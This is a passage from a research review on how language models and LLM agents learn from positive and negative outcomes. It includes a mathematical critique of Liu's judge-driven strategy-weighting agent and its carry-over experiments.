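Their fit also can't reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. The researchers capped the inverse temperature β at 5, and nearly all the β estimates reached the cap. Suppose a win counts as 1, and the learner values one planet at its true value of 0.25 and the other at zero. At β = 5, it picks the higher-valued planet only 78% of the time. Repeating that choice 97% of the time would take a β of about 14, or an added tendency to repeat choices (perseveration). Wang and colleagues regard the high β values as genuine, but they also suggest adding perseveration to check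 whether the model is wrong.

### Models that follow the last outcome

Other language models have done almost the opposite. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Participants chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after every choice.

The models mostly picked whichever option had just paid more. This rule predicted between 78% and 91% of their choices, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history, compared with 67% of people's. It amounts to a learning rate of 1 for every surprise, good or bad, because each new outcome replaces the old estimate. After a rare loss of 10 points, the models usually abandoned the option that had caused it, but one trial later the loss had almost no effect on their choices.

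Choosing by the last outcome can look like optimism, meaning a general tendency to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. One gamble won 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10, so it lost points on average. The models chose it over a sure zero on 74% to 90% of trials, compared with 71% for people. But they chose the reverse gamble, which lost 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise won 10, on only 14% to 49% of trials. Neglect of rare outcomes explains both results, whereas optimism would have made the second gamble attractive.

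The type of feedback may explain some of the conflict with the planet experiment. A model that sees both payoffs always knows which option would have won last time, while a model that sees only its own miss learns nothing new about the alternative. The two studies also used different models, so a direct comparison would require testing the same model on both tasks.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task and found a third pattern. All five models scored higher than people and chose more consistently. Their fitted learning rates were also higher, which Li and colleagues interpret as a heavier reliance on accumulated past outcomes. Four of the five also reacted more strongly to losses than people did. This reaction reflects how bad a loss is judged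 to be, which is separate from α−, the rate at which a loss changes an estimate. Still, the result makes it unlikely that language models in general disregard bad outcomes.

### Repetition when there is nothing to learn

The bonus from unequal learning disappears when results are not surprising, so if a model keeps repeating a choice whose result it already knows, something else must be the cause.

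*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested this with more recent models. In its task, the model searches for the best of 160,000 imaginary protein variants. It can make 60 slightly noisy measurements, each of either a new variant or one it has already tested. The table shows the share of measurements that were repeats, for a generated set of values and for real data on a protein called GB1.

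| Tested system | Generated values | GB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 96% |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 11% |
| Simple scripted strategy | 24% | 1% |

When the researchers removed the noise, the three models that repeated most still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Without noise, a repeat returns exactly the same number, so unequal learning can't explain these repeats. Karim and Keon found a simpler cause than habit, which could also explain them. Most variants don't work, and most of the new ones these models proposed were rejected. All three models repeated less when the researchers gave them a list of untried variants. Giving them a summary of their past readings changed the share of measurements used on repeats by at most five percentage points.

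Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. Its final choice was often a variant it had measured only once, and it lost more than the scripted strategy did by passing over better variants it had already tested. The highest of many noisy readings is usually high partly by luck, so a learner that trusts that reading will overrate its pick even if it treats good and bad readings alike.

Players can also repeat a choice because they already know it works. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and then guess its recipe. A correct recipe works every time. The 175 human players picked the same potion twice in a row on 54% of trials, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more successfully than people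 during the game but did much worse in a surprise test on all the potions, because they had kept making ones they already knew. This is a reasonable strategy for a player who wants successes and doesn't expect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated potions even though it succeeded less often than people did. This could be perseveration, or it could reflect the repeated attempts needed to find a recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated potions about as often as people did and learned nearly all the recipes.

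### Leaving an option that stops working

A repetitive agent faces a harder test when an option that used to work starts to fail. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of software tools that did the same job. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the working group changed without notice. After each of the later changes, the agent had 25 turns to adapt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and MiMo-V2.5 called the same combination of groups on every turn in 66% of these 25-turn periods, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50% and GPT-5.5 in 9%.

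When the only group that worked was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%. GPT-5.5 did this largely by calling several groups at once instead of committing to one.

Unequal learning alone poorly explains why an agent would stay with a failing group for 25 turns. With α− at 0.10, even an estimate that starts at 1 falls below one half after seven failures in a row. An agent that repeats the same failing combination for a whole period is either learning almost nothing from failure or following a routine regardless of its estimates.

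Ye then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. The score for keeping to the working group of tools after every change, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It barely improved for the other two models.

Results on simpler tasks also vary by model. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports almost no perseveration for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a rate of about 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast on the easy version. Centaur is a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, including a task with reversing payoffs. Even so, when *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on options whose payoff rates of 80% and 20% swapped halfway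 through, it shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and its runs varied widely.

### Choosing which evidence to look for

In a bandit task, a learner that stops choosing an option also stops learning about it. A model that looks only for evidence supporting its current belief has a similar problem, even if it correctly weighs everything it finds. Psychologists also call this selective search confirmation bias, but it differs from unequal learning rates, which affect how far the evidence moves an estimate.

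*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a number game first used with people in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Proposing a triple that doesn't fit the model's current guess can show that the guess is too narrow. Across the standard runs of eleven models, such triples made up between 12% and 42% of tests. In the 1960 study, the figure was 64% for people whose first announced rule was correct and 19% for the rest.

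Models that ran more tests that broke their own guess tended to find more rules. But when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, it found 41% of rules instead of 33%, even though the share of its tests that broke its guess fell from a third to an eighth. Reasoning therefore helped in some other way. Instructions borrowed from research on people, such as testing a triple opposite to the last one, raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

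Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested separately how ten models search for evidence and how they use it. The models, which included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about invented facts by searching a small set of documents. In some trials the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, and the share of trials in which its searches found any contrary document fell by 41 points. When it did open a contrary document, it never gave the user's wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the contrary documents but still gave the wrong answer in 45% of those trials. Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The models may have been deferring to the user, since their own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects.

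In a controlled test of repetition from the same study, Xiao and Yu gave the agent a prewritten search history that followed a dead end for ten steps, and compared it with an equally long history of neutral searches. The dead-end history made eight of the nine models tested less likely to change direction. The rate of changing direction fell by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. This resembles perseveration, but a dead end contains plausible leads rather than a series of clear failures, so the agent may have treated these steps as progress.

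Telling the agent that the earlier work was its own, rather than someone else's, made no detectable difference for any model. If Claude v1.3 had a general tendency to stick with choices attributed to itself, the newer models don't seem to share it, at least when searching. But both results could be right, because Xiao and Yu measured changes of search strategy, while Schubert and colleagues measured learning from payoffs.

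### What an agent starts with

Some models stay with an early choice, some follow the last outcome, and some change their behaviour when the prompt tells them to. These results don't support a single built-in bias that every agent inherits from its language model. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) also found that the meanings of the options' names bias how models explore. The only direct estimate of unequal learning rates in these experiments is for Claude v1.3, an old model, and it comes from a fit that left out habit. The studies of newer models give better evidence of repetition, but they don't estimate α+ and α− separately.

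Language models allow a more controlled test than people do, because a researcher can write the whole history. The researcher can give a model three histories with identical choices, changing only the last payoff so that it equals the average so far, is 20 points higher, or is 20 points lower, and then measure the probability of each next choice. A habit of repeating choices adds the same amount to the log-odds of repetition in all three versions, because the choices are the same. If the model learns more from wins than from losses, the higher payoff should raise the log-odds of repeating the last choice, relative to the average payoff, by more than the lower payoff reduces them. This test would avoid most of the problems with fitted learning rates, and a researcher could repeat it with thousands of histories.

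How much these tendencies matter also depends on whether the language model chooses the strategy. In Liu's agent it doesn't, so its in-context habits have no direct influence on that choice, and any imbalance between wins and losses in the weights comes from the update rule and the judge's verdicts. In an agent where the model reads a record of past results and decides what to try next, its tendencies would affect every choice.

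## What unequal win and loss updates do inside a judge-fed agent

Liu's agent moves a strategy's weight twice as far after a win as after a loss. This update rule looks like a hard-coded positivity bias, but the agent also rescales its weights after every round, which can remove most of the imbalance.

### Two versions of the rule

The agent's 11 strategies start with equal weights of 1/11, or about 9.1%. After the judge compares the drawn strategy with the fixed rival, the agent changes only the drawn strategy's weight, never setting it below 0.001. It then rescales all the weights.

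In *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, Liu multiplies the weight by 1.08 after a win and by 0.96 after a loss, and *Calibrating the Evaluator* gives the same rule. *EPC* (2026), an anonymous protocol for repeating these experiments, instead adds 0.08 after a win and subtracts 0.04 after a loss.

In the first round, adding changes a strategy's weight much more than multiplying does. After a win, multiplying raises the weight from 9.1% to 9.7%, while adding raises it to 15.8%. After a loss, multiplying lowers the weight from 9.1% to 8.8%, while adding lowers it to 5.3%.

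None of these three papers works out what the rules do on average. The derivations below are new and use only the rules as printed.

### Adding to the weight

Write w for the list of weights, e for a list with a 1 for the drawn strategy and 0 for the others, and δ for the step, which is 0.08 or −0.04. Adding δ to one weight makes the total 1 + δ, so after rescaling

new w = (w + δe) / (1 + δ) = w + [δ / (1 + δ)] × (e − w)

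After a win, every weight moves 7.4% of the way towards the state in which the agent always uses the strategy it drew. After a loss, every weight moves away from that state by 4.2% of the distance.

Now suppose strategy i beats the rival with probability pᵢ. When the agent draws it, the average fraction moved is

gᵢ = 0.074pᵢ − 0.042(1 − pᵢ) = 0.116pᵢ − 0.042

Strategy i gains when the agent draws it and gᵢ is positive, and it loses a share of its weight when another strategy gains. Adding up these cases, each weighted by how often it happens, gives

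average change in wᵢ = wᵢ × (gᵢ − average g) = 0.116 × wᵢ × (pᵢ − average p)

where both averages use the current weights. The −0.042 disappears because it is the same for every strategy. So a strategy gains weight on average when its win rate is above the weighted average, whatever the two step sizes are.

The step sizes affect only the speed. With equal steps of 0.06, the factor is 0.120 instead of 0.116. A strategy that wins 80% of its comparisons when the average is 50% grows by about 3.5% of its weight per round under the unequal steps and 3.6% under the equal ones.

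This also follows from the earlier description of unequal learning as equal learning plus a bonus. Steps of 0.08 and −0.04 are the same as steps of 0.06 and −0.06 with a bonus of 0.02 for whichever strategy the agent drew. A strategy with twice the weight is drawn twice as often, so it receives twice as much bonus in total. The bonuses therefore raise all the weights by the same percentage on average, and rescaling cancels that increase.

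The win step is an old learning rule called Cross learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports Börgers and Sarin's 1997 result that, with very small steps, this rule follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In that equation, as given in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), each strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The average change derived above has the same form, with win rates as payoffs.

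The loss step matters little for the direction of learning. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an even more lopsided rule, "linear reward-inaction", which uses the same win step but changes nothing after a failure. Setting the loss step to zero in the derivation leaves the average change proportional to wᵢ × (pᵢ − average p), so an agent that ignored every loss would still, on average, shift weight towards strategies that win more often than the others. But the survey notes that this rule always ends up choosing a single action, and it can settle on that action by luck.

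### What a coin-flip judge does

Suppose the judge decides each verdict by coin toss. Every strategy then wins half the time, so pᵢ equals the average and no weight tends to rise or fall. But the weights still move randomly after every verdict, and these moves gradually concentrate the weight onto fewer strategies.

A simple way to follow this is the chance D that two independent draws from the current weights would pick different strategies. D starts at 10/11, or 91%, and would be zero if one strategy had all the weight. Under the adding rule, squaring the moves and averaging gives

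average new D = D × (1 − average of [δ / (1 + δ)]²)

When the judge decides by coin flip, D falls by an average of 0.36% per round, whether the two steps are 0.08 and 0.04 or both 0.06. At that rate it halves in about 190 rounds. A strategy that loses early becomes unlikely to be drawn again, so it has few chances to recover, while a lucky one keeps getting drawn.

Liu measures concentration with an index, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The index is 0 when all the weights are equal and, as Liu notes, at most √10, or about 3.2, with 11 strategies. Its square is 11 × (1 − D) − 1. By this formula, a coin-flip judge brings the index to about 0.75 after 16 rounds and 1.0 after 30. According to *EPC*, the step sizes were chosen to produce an index of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 within 30 rounds. A judge with no preferences would usually produce a value in that range, so such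 a value isn't evidence that a judge has preferences.

A judge that passes everything also gives every strategy the same win rate, so it causes no average drift. But it speeds up the random concentration, because every update now uses the larger win step. D falls by 0.55% per round with a win step of 0.08, compared with 0.32% with a win step of 0.06.

The agent keeps every weight at or above 0.001, which slightly complicates these figures. Subtracting 0.04 from a weight of 0.02 would give a negative number, so the agent sets the weight to 0.001 instead. Strategies with low weights therefore lose less than the formula implies, which slows the concentration of weight.

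The floor doesn't prevent concentration in the long run, because the printed rule applies it only to the strategy just drawn. Once one strategy dominates and wins half its rounds, a win followed by a loss shrinks all the other weights by about 3.5%. With equal steps of 0.06, the same two rounds would raise the other weights by about 0.4%, so the agent wouldn't settle completely on one strategy. The imbalance does cause this concentration, but the effect takes hundreds of rounds to matter, and each phase of Liu's experiments lasts between 16 and 50 rounds. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that even a Cross learner without a floor stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1.

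### Multiplying the weight

Multiplying a weight by 1 + δ is the same as adding δ times that weight. The formula for the adding rule therefore still works if δ is replaced by δ × wₛ, where wₛ is the weight of the drawn strategy:

new w = w + [δwₛ / (1 + δwₛ)] × (e − w)

Each move is now roughly proportional to the weight the strategy already has. A heavy strategy is drawn more often and gets a larger bonus each time, so its average bonus grows with the square of its weight. Rescaling can't remove that, because the bonuses no longer raise all the weights by the same percentage.

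With a coin-flip judge, the average step is 0.02, and the average change is approximately

0.02 × wᵢ × (wᵢ − sum of the squared weights)

A strategy tends to gain weight if its weight is above the sum of the squared weights, and to lose weight if it is below. If one strategy has a weight of 40% and ten others have 6% each, that sum is about 0.20. The 40% strategy then gains about 0.15 percentage points per round on average, even though the judge's verdicts are random, with wins and losses equally likely. With equal steps of 0.06 for wins and losses, its weight would barely change. If losses counted for more than wins, its weight would tend to shrink.

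The effect can outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose one of the ten light strategies wins 70% of its comparisons while all the others, including the heavy one, win 50%. Under the multiplying rule with steps of 0.08 and 0.04, the better strategy slowly loses weight on average, and the heavy one gains. The better strategy gains if the steps under that rule are equal, and it gains under the adding rule with either pair of steps.

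In *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu writes that a strategy gains weight if it wins more than 33% of its comparisons, so even weak preferences build up. This is approximately true, but only before rescaling. If the updates are added, one win exactly offsets two losses, so the break-even win rate is one third. If they are multiplied, one win and two losses leave 99.5% of the original weight (1.08 × 0.96 × 0.96), and the long-run break-even rate is about 35%.

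After rescaling, neither figure determines whether a strategy gains weight. Under the adding rule, a strategy that wins 40% of the time loses weight on average if the others win 50% of the time, and no strategy tends to gain weight if they all win 40% of the time.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) comes close to the result for the multiplying rule. It studies several agents that judge one another's answers, and an appendix expands the rule in the same way. But it then assumes that all the weights are nearly equal, which removes the advantage of heavily weighted strategies from the calculation.

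### Which rule the experiments used

Liu's results from the first experiment in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* are enough to determine which rule that agent ran. GPT-4o judged 16 rounds, after which the step-by-step strategy had 48.4% of the weight and the index was 1.464. The table compares these results with the highest values each rule could produce, which would occur if the agent drew the same strategy all 16 times and the judge passed it every time. The last row uses the average index from Liu's 200 simulated runs with a coin-flip judge.

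| Quantity after 16 rounds | Multiplying | Adding | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, at most | 25.5% | 73% | 48.4% |
| Index, at most | 0.57 | 2.24 | 1.464 |
| Index with a coin-flip judge | about 0.07 | about 0.75 | 0.716 |

The multiplying rule can't produce the reported weights. Three strategies tied at 6.0%, probably because the agent never drew them, and the top weight was eight times as large. If each win multiplied a strategy's weight by 1.08, it would need 27 wins to get that far ahead.

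The adding rule can reproduce all 11 reported weights to within half a percentage point in 16 rounds. In one sequence that does so, the step-by-step strategy wins seven times, the instruction to cite evidence wins twice, and six other strategies share the seven losses. These nine wins and seven losses would leave each undrawn strategy at 6.05%. Other sequences might also fit, so this one may not be what happened.

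Liu reports an average index of 0.741 across ten later 16-round runs in which the model DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers. This is also above 0.57, the highest value that multiplying could produce. So the 8% and 4% in the printed equation were almost certainly 8 and 4 percentage points in the code.

*Calibrating the Evaluator* needs the same correction. It compares the standard rule, which it prints as multiplying the weight, with a version that asks the judge for a probability c and adds 0.08 × (2c − 1) to the weight. If the code had followed the equations, the two agents would have differed in two ways, and multiplying alone would have made the standard agent's weights change much less. With 30 rounds and 11 strategies, the agent initially draws each strategy about three times, and three wins under multiplying raise a weight by only about a quarter. Liu reports far larger shifts for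 the standard rule, so the code probably added to the weight in both versions.

*Contagion Networks* seems to be the exception. Its agents have five strategies and draw two in each round. The winner's weight is multiplied by 1.08 and the loser's by 0.96, with a floor of 0.01. After the initial self-judged rounds, the index was between 0.19 and 0.34, and no weight was above 33%. When coin flips replaced the judges for 20 rounds, the weights moved by an average of 0.169, measured as the distance moved divided by the length of the starting weight vector. A calculation like the one above gives about 0.16 if updates multiply the weights and several times more if they add to them.

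Those coin flips moved the weights about as far as real judges did. The average for real judges was 0.149, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.589). Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu gives averages of 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real judges, and that difference isn't significant either (p = 0.18). With either pair of figures, most of the movement could be random.

Even in these agents, the larger step for wins should have had little effect. They draw strategies using a softmax of the weights, so a strategy with a weight of 0.33 is drawn only about 17% more often than one with a weight of 0.17. Each strategy therefore gets its percentage bonus about equally often, and rescaling the weights removes most of the bonus. Unequal steps clearly favor heavily weighted strategies only when the agent both draws strategies in proportion to their weight and updates each weight by multiplying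 its current value.

### A strategy that competes with itself

The step-by-step instruction is both the fixed rival and one of the 11 strategies the agent can draw, so it sometimes competes with itself. Liu warns that random verdicts in those contests could raise its weight even if all the strategies were equally good, because wins count for more than losses.

The algebra doesn't support this explanation. If the judge picks at random, every strategy wins half of its comparisons, including the step-by-step strategy when it is compared with itself. Additive updates then produce no drift, and multiplicative updates favour whichever strategy already has more weight. If the judge prefers step-by-step answers, the other strategies win less than half the time and the step-by-step strategy gains, but it would also gain if win and loss updates were equal.

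A different problem could favour the step-by-step strategy. The printed equation records a win when the judge chooses the drawn strategy. When the step-by-step strategy competes with itself, both answers carry its name, so if the code checks the winner's name, it records a win whichever answer the judge picks.

Under the adding rule, this would raise the strategy's weight from 9% to roughly 20% in 16 rounds, even if every other verdict were a coin flip. Making the win and loss steps equal wouldn't help, because the error is in the win rate. The reconstructed sequence, in which the strategy wins all seven of its rounds, fits this explanation, but a judge with a strong preference for the first of two similar answers could produce the same record. Someone with the agent's log could tell which explanation is right. A designer could avoid the problem by skipping the update whenever the two strategies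 are the same.

### The reason given for unequal steps

*EPC* attributes the choice of 0.08 and 0.04 to noise in the judge's verdicts. It argues that an agent should correct a false reward (a win for a strategy the judge doesn't really prefer) more aggressively than a false penalty.

To correct false rewards quickly, the loss step would have to be larger than the win step. With the chosen steps, a win adds 0.08 and a loss subtracts 0.04, so it takes two losses to cancel one mistaken win, while a single win more than makes up for a mistaken loss.

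Under the adding rule, swapping the win and loss steps would change little on average. A win step of 0.04 and a loss step of 0.08 give a speed factor of 0.125, compared with 0.116 before the swap, and strategies still gain or lose according to whether their win rate is above average. A judge that wrongly favours one strategy would raise that strategy's win rate, and the agent would shift towards it under either arrangement. The protocol lists the larger win step as a limitation that may inflate the measured shifts. The algebra gives little reason to expect this, and Liu found large shifts with both unequal and equal steps on the same version of GPT-4o.

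### Relative and absolute scores

Unequal learning rates distort a person's estimates in a bandit task because each option has its own score. Raising the estimate for one symbol doesn't lower the estimate for another, so the chosen symbol keeps its bonus. In Liu's agent, the weights must sum to 1, so a bonus shared out in proportion to the weights leaves them unchanged. Comparing strategies with a fixed rival wouldn't remove the bonus by itself. If the agent kept a separate running score of how often each strategy beat the rival, unequal learning rates would inflate those scores as they do in the bandit task.

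*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store past attempts, give each one a utility score, and use the scores to decide which attempts to reuse. A judge often sets the score. *RoMeRL* (2026) says such systems commonly keep a separate score for every stored attempt and update it from later results.

If an agent of this kind used learning rates of 0.08 after good surprises and 0.04 after bad ones, the score of a stored attempt that helped half the time would settle at 0.67. An equally useful attempt that the agent had never reused would keep its starting score, say 0.5. The agent would then prefer the reused attempt, as a person with a positivity bias does.

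*RegimeCouncil* (2026) compares an agent's answers to the same question with and without its memory and scores the difference, so a hard question doesn't count against the memory. But an agent that learned more from positive differences than from negative ones would still overrate its memory.

When only one answer's outcome is available, *RegimeCouncil* divides the feedback by the probability that the agent would choose that action. Applying this correction to the multiplying rule removes the advantage of heavy strategies. Multiplying changes the drawn strategy's weight by δ × wₛ, and wₛ is also the probability of drawing it. Dividing the change by that probability leaves δ, which is the adding rule. But a rarely drawn strategy can then lose or gain most of its weight on a single verdict, so *RegimeCouncil* keeps every action's probability at 5% or more. Liu's floor is only 0.1%, and a strategy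 at that level would be drawn about once in a thousand rounds.

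## Experiments with agents that adapt to a judge's verdicts

The numbers from Liu's first experiment imply that the agent adds its updates to the weights. If so, a larger step for wins than for losses should make almost no difference within 30 rounds. Liu ran several experiments relevant to this prediction in May and June 2026. They are a small body of work by a single author, with one to 30 runs per condition, and Liu put the cost of the main set at about $44.

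### How the experiments work

In most runs, DeepSeek-chat writes the answers and a different model judges them. The judges include the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. In some runs, DeepSeek-chat judges its own answers.

*EPC* uses eight text tasks, such as explaining why the sky is blue, and eight "visual" tasks, such as describing how to compose a photograph of a sunset. Only GPT-4o-mini received real images, so for every other judge the visual tasks were also text. Three of the agent's eleven strategies, such as forming a mental image before answering, are meant for visual tasks.

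The main experiments have four phases, usually of 30 rounds each:

1. The agent starts with equal weights and adapts to verdicts on text tasks.
2. It starts again with equal weights and adapts to verdicts on visual tasks.
3. It takes the weights from phase 1 and continues on visual tasks.
4. It takes the weights from phase 2 and continues on text tasks.

If the judge's verdicts on text tasks have a lasting effect, the weights after phase 3 should differ from those after phase 2, even though the agent has just practised the same visual tasks in both phases.

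### How far the weights concentrate

Before running the four phases, Liu measured the concentration index after 16 rounds of mixed tasks.

| Source of the verdicts | Index | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.464 | One run |
| Coin flip | 0.716 | Average of 200 simulated runs |
| DeepSeek-chat judging itself | 0.461 | Text-only baseline |
| Correctness check | 0.251 | Coin flips on visual tasks |

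The GPT-4o result is the best evidence in the series that a judge's preferences changed an agent's weights. Single coin-flip runs vary around their average by about 0.2, so luck alone would rarely produce 1.464. But the result comes from one run, and it may partly reflect the possible scoring error described earlier, in which the step-by-step strategy always wins against itself.

The self-judging figure was not replicated in the ten later runs, which averaged 0.741, about the same as a coin flip. Liu had concluded from the original, lower figure that self-judging preserves variety, and that GPT-4o's verdicts concentrated the weights 3.2 times as much as self-judging did. With the later figure, the ratio is 2.0.

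With the correctness check, the agent didn't change its weights when both answers were right or both were wrong. A low index therefore partly reflects fewer updates, so the gap between 0.251 and 1.464 doesn't measure the judge's bias, although Liu suggests it does. Eight rounds of coin flips on the visual tasks would typically give an index of about 0.5, which is higher than 0.251, so the agent probably made even fewer updates than the description implies.

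Liu also reports that visual tasks concentrated the weights more than text tasks, with an index of 1.464 compared with 1.348. The tasks alternated within a single run, so the two indexes may describe the same weights one round apart. Undoing one final win for the step-by-step strategy changes the reported weights to a set with an index of 1.349. The two sets would be 0.041 apart, close to the distance of 0.043 that Liu reports.

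### Measuring what carries over

For the four-phase experiments, Liu uses a carry-over measure called γ. To find how much text training affects visual tasks, take the weights after phase 3, subtract the weights after phase 2, and divide the length of the difference by the length of the phase 2 weights:

γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖

The length of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose three strategies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after visual training alone, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 after text training followed by visual training. The differences are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, with a length of 0.28. The visual-only weights have a length of 0.62, so γ is 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.46.

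Liu treats values above 0.5 as substantial carry-over. With GPT-4o as the judge in May, carry-over averaged 1.176 from text to visual tasks and 1.089 from visual to text tasks over eight runs. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.7-plus gave averages between 0.94 and 1.15.

None of these experiments included a coin-flip judge, so Liu had no measurement of how large γ is when there is nothing to carry over. The formula used earlier for random concentration can supply an estimate. With 11 strategies and the adding rule, coin flips bring the sum of the squared weights to about 0.18 after 30 rounds and 0.27 after 60. Phase 3 ends after 60 rounds in total and phase 2 after 30. Because the two sets of weights come from unrelated coin flips, the products of their matching weights add up to 1/11 on average, so the average squared distance between them is

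0.27 + 0.18 − 2/11 ≈ 0.27

Dividing by 0.18 and taking the square root gives a γ of about 1.2. The minimum weight of 0.001 and the variation between runs lower this slightly, to perhaps 1.1. A judge that tossed coins would therefore produce about as much "carry-over" as GPT-4o did. (If the agent multiplied its weights instead, coin flips would give only about 0.17, which is another sign that the code adds.)

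A judge that strongly favours one strategy would produce a low γ, because every phase would end with most of the weight on that strategy. Values around 1.1 could come from a judge that favours different strategies for text and visual tasks, or from one whose verdicts depend little on the strategies.

The closest thing to a baseline in the series is a pair of controls that kept the type of task the same. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a distance between two sets of probabilities that runs from 0 to about 0.69. The JSD was 0.049 for the text control and 0.119 for the visual one, compared with 0.19 to 0.34 for most runs that changed the type of task. If each control compared a run with its own continuation, coin flips would produce a similar gap between the controls and the other runs, because the average squared distance under coin flips is 0.08 between a run and its continuation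 but 0.27 between unrelated runs.

Other research on judges shows how much a baseline can matter. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges' preference for their own answers with the errors that judges of similar ability make anyway. This baseline removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of maths problems. On a multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference, so a baseline can also confirm that an effect is real.

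### Equal steps against unequal steps

Four of Liu's experiments used equal steps for wins and losses. Each pair of figures in the table shows carry-over from text to visual tasks first, then from visual to text tasks. The first row gives JSD, and the other rows give γ.

| Experiment | Runs per setting | Unequal steps | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early check | 3 | No matched runs | 0.20 and 0.22 |
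| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-4o, both settings on 27 June | 5 | 1.254 and 0.948 | 1.007 and 1.114 |
| Calibration study | 5 | 0.924 and 1.580 | 0.868 and 1.024 |

The early check shows only that the weights still moved when the steps were equal. It had three runs and no matched runs with unequal steps, so it can't show whether equal steps made the weights move less.

In June, GPT-4o gave a γ of exactly zero in all eight runs with equal steps. The unequal version had given about 1.1 in May, but when Liu repeated it in June, it also gave zero in all eight runs, so whatever caused the zeros affected both settings.

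The 27 June comparison is the best controlled, because both settings ran that day on the same named version of GPT-4o. With unequal steps, carry-over was 0.25 higher from text to visual tasks and 0.17 lower from visual to text tasks. In May, individual text-to-visual runs had a standard deviation of 0.38. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of five runs would typically differ by about 0.24 by chance.

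Only the calibration study suggests that unequal steps increase carry-over. From visual to text tasks, γ was 1.580 with unequal steps and 1.024 with equal ones. Liu doesn't report results for individual runs or their spread, so we can't tell whether one or two unusual runs produced the gap. In the 27 June comparison, carry-over from visual to text tasks was slightly lower with unequal steps.

Liu concludes that carry-over is robust to the choice of step sizes. The results fit the algebra but test it only weakly. A judge that decided by coin flip would give a γ of about 1.2 with either pair of step sizes, because both pairs scatter the weights equally fast. The similar values therefore can't show whether step sizes matter when a judge has real preferences.

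Even a reliable difference in γ wouldn't show that the agent overrated a strategy or repeated it for longer than its results justified. γ measures only the distance between two sets of weights, and Liu's agent has no expectations that could be too high.

### Runs that came out at exactly zero

Liu attributes the June zeros to a silent change to GPT-4o, and concludes more broadly that measurements of commercial judges can go out of date within weeks. Such changes can happen, but one is unlikely to explain exact zeros.

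The agent changes a weight in every round in which a judge picks a winner, and two separately trained sets of weights will almost never match exactly. If the agent drew the step-by-step strategy in every round and always won, that strategy's weight would reach 91% after the 30 rounds of phase 2 and 99% after the 60 rounds up to the end of phase 3. Even this extreme case gives a γ of about 0.09.

Under the *EPC* protocol, the agent skips the update if it can't read the verdict as A or B. If every call to the judge failed, all the weights would stay at 1/11, and every distance between them would be exactly zero.

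Several details fit this explanation:

- The runs with qwen-plus stopped after 7 of a planned 30 because the account ran out of money. Liu reported five non-zero runs, with averages of 1.119 and 0.988. The later audit lists 30 runs with averages of 0.187 and 0.165, of which 83% were zero. Five runs with the earlier averages plus 25 zeros give exactly these figures.
- When DeepSeek-chat judged itself, only the first of 30 runs gave a non-zero γ. Yet the same model had produced plenty of movement in the ten shorter runs described above.
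- One test with GPT-4o recorded a concentration index of 0 and an accuracy of 0. Liu excluded it as a "data artifact".
- In May and June, Liu reached GPT-4o through a reselling service called api2d. On 27 June, through a different service, the same named version gave values of about 1 again.

A change to GPT-4o could have caused the zeros by making the verdicts unreadable, in which case the zeros would not be evidence of the judge's preferences. Liu saved the weights from the June runs, so this would be easy to check. If every weight is still 1/11, the agent never learned anything.

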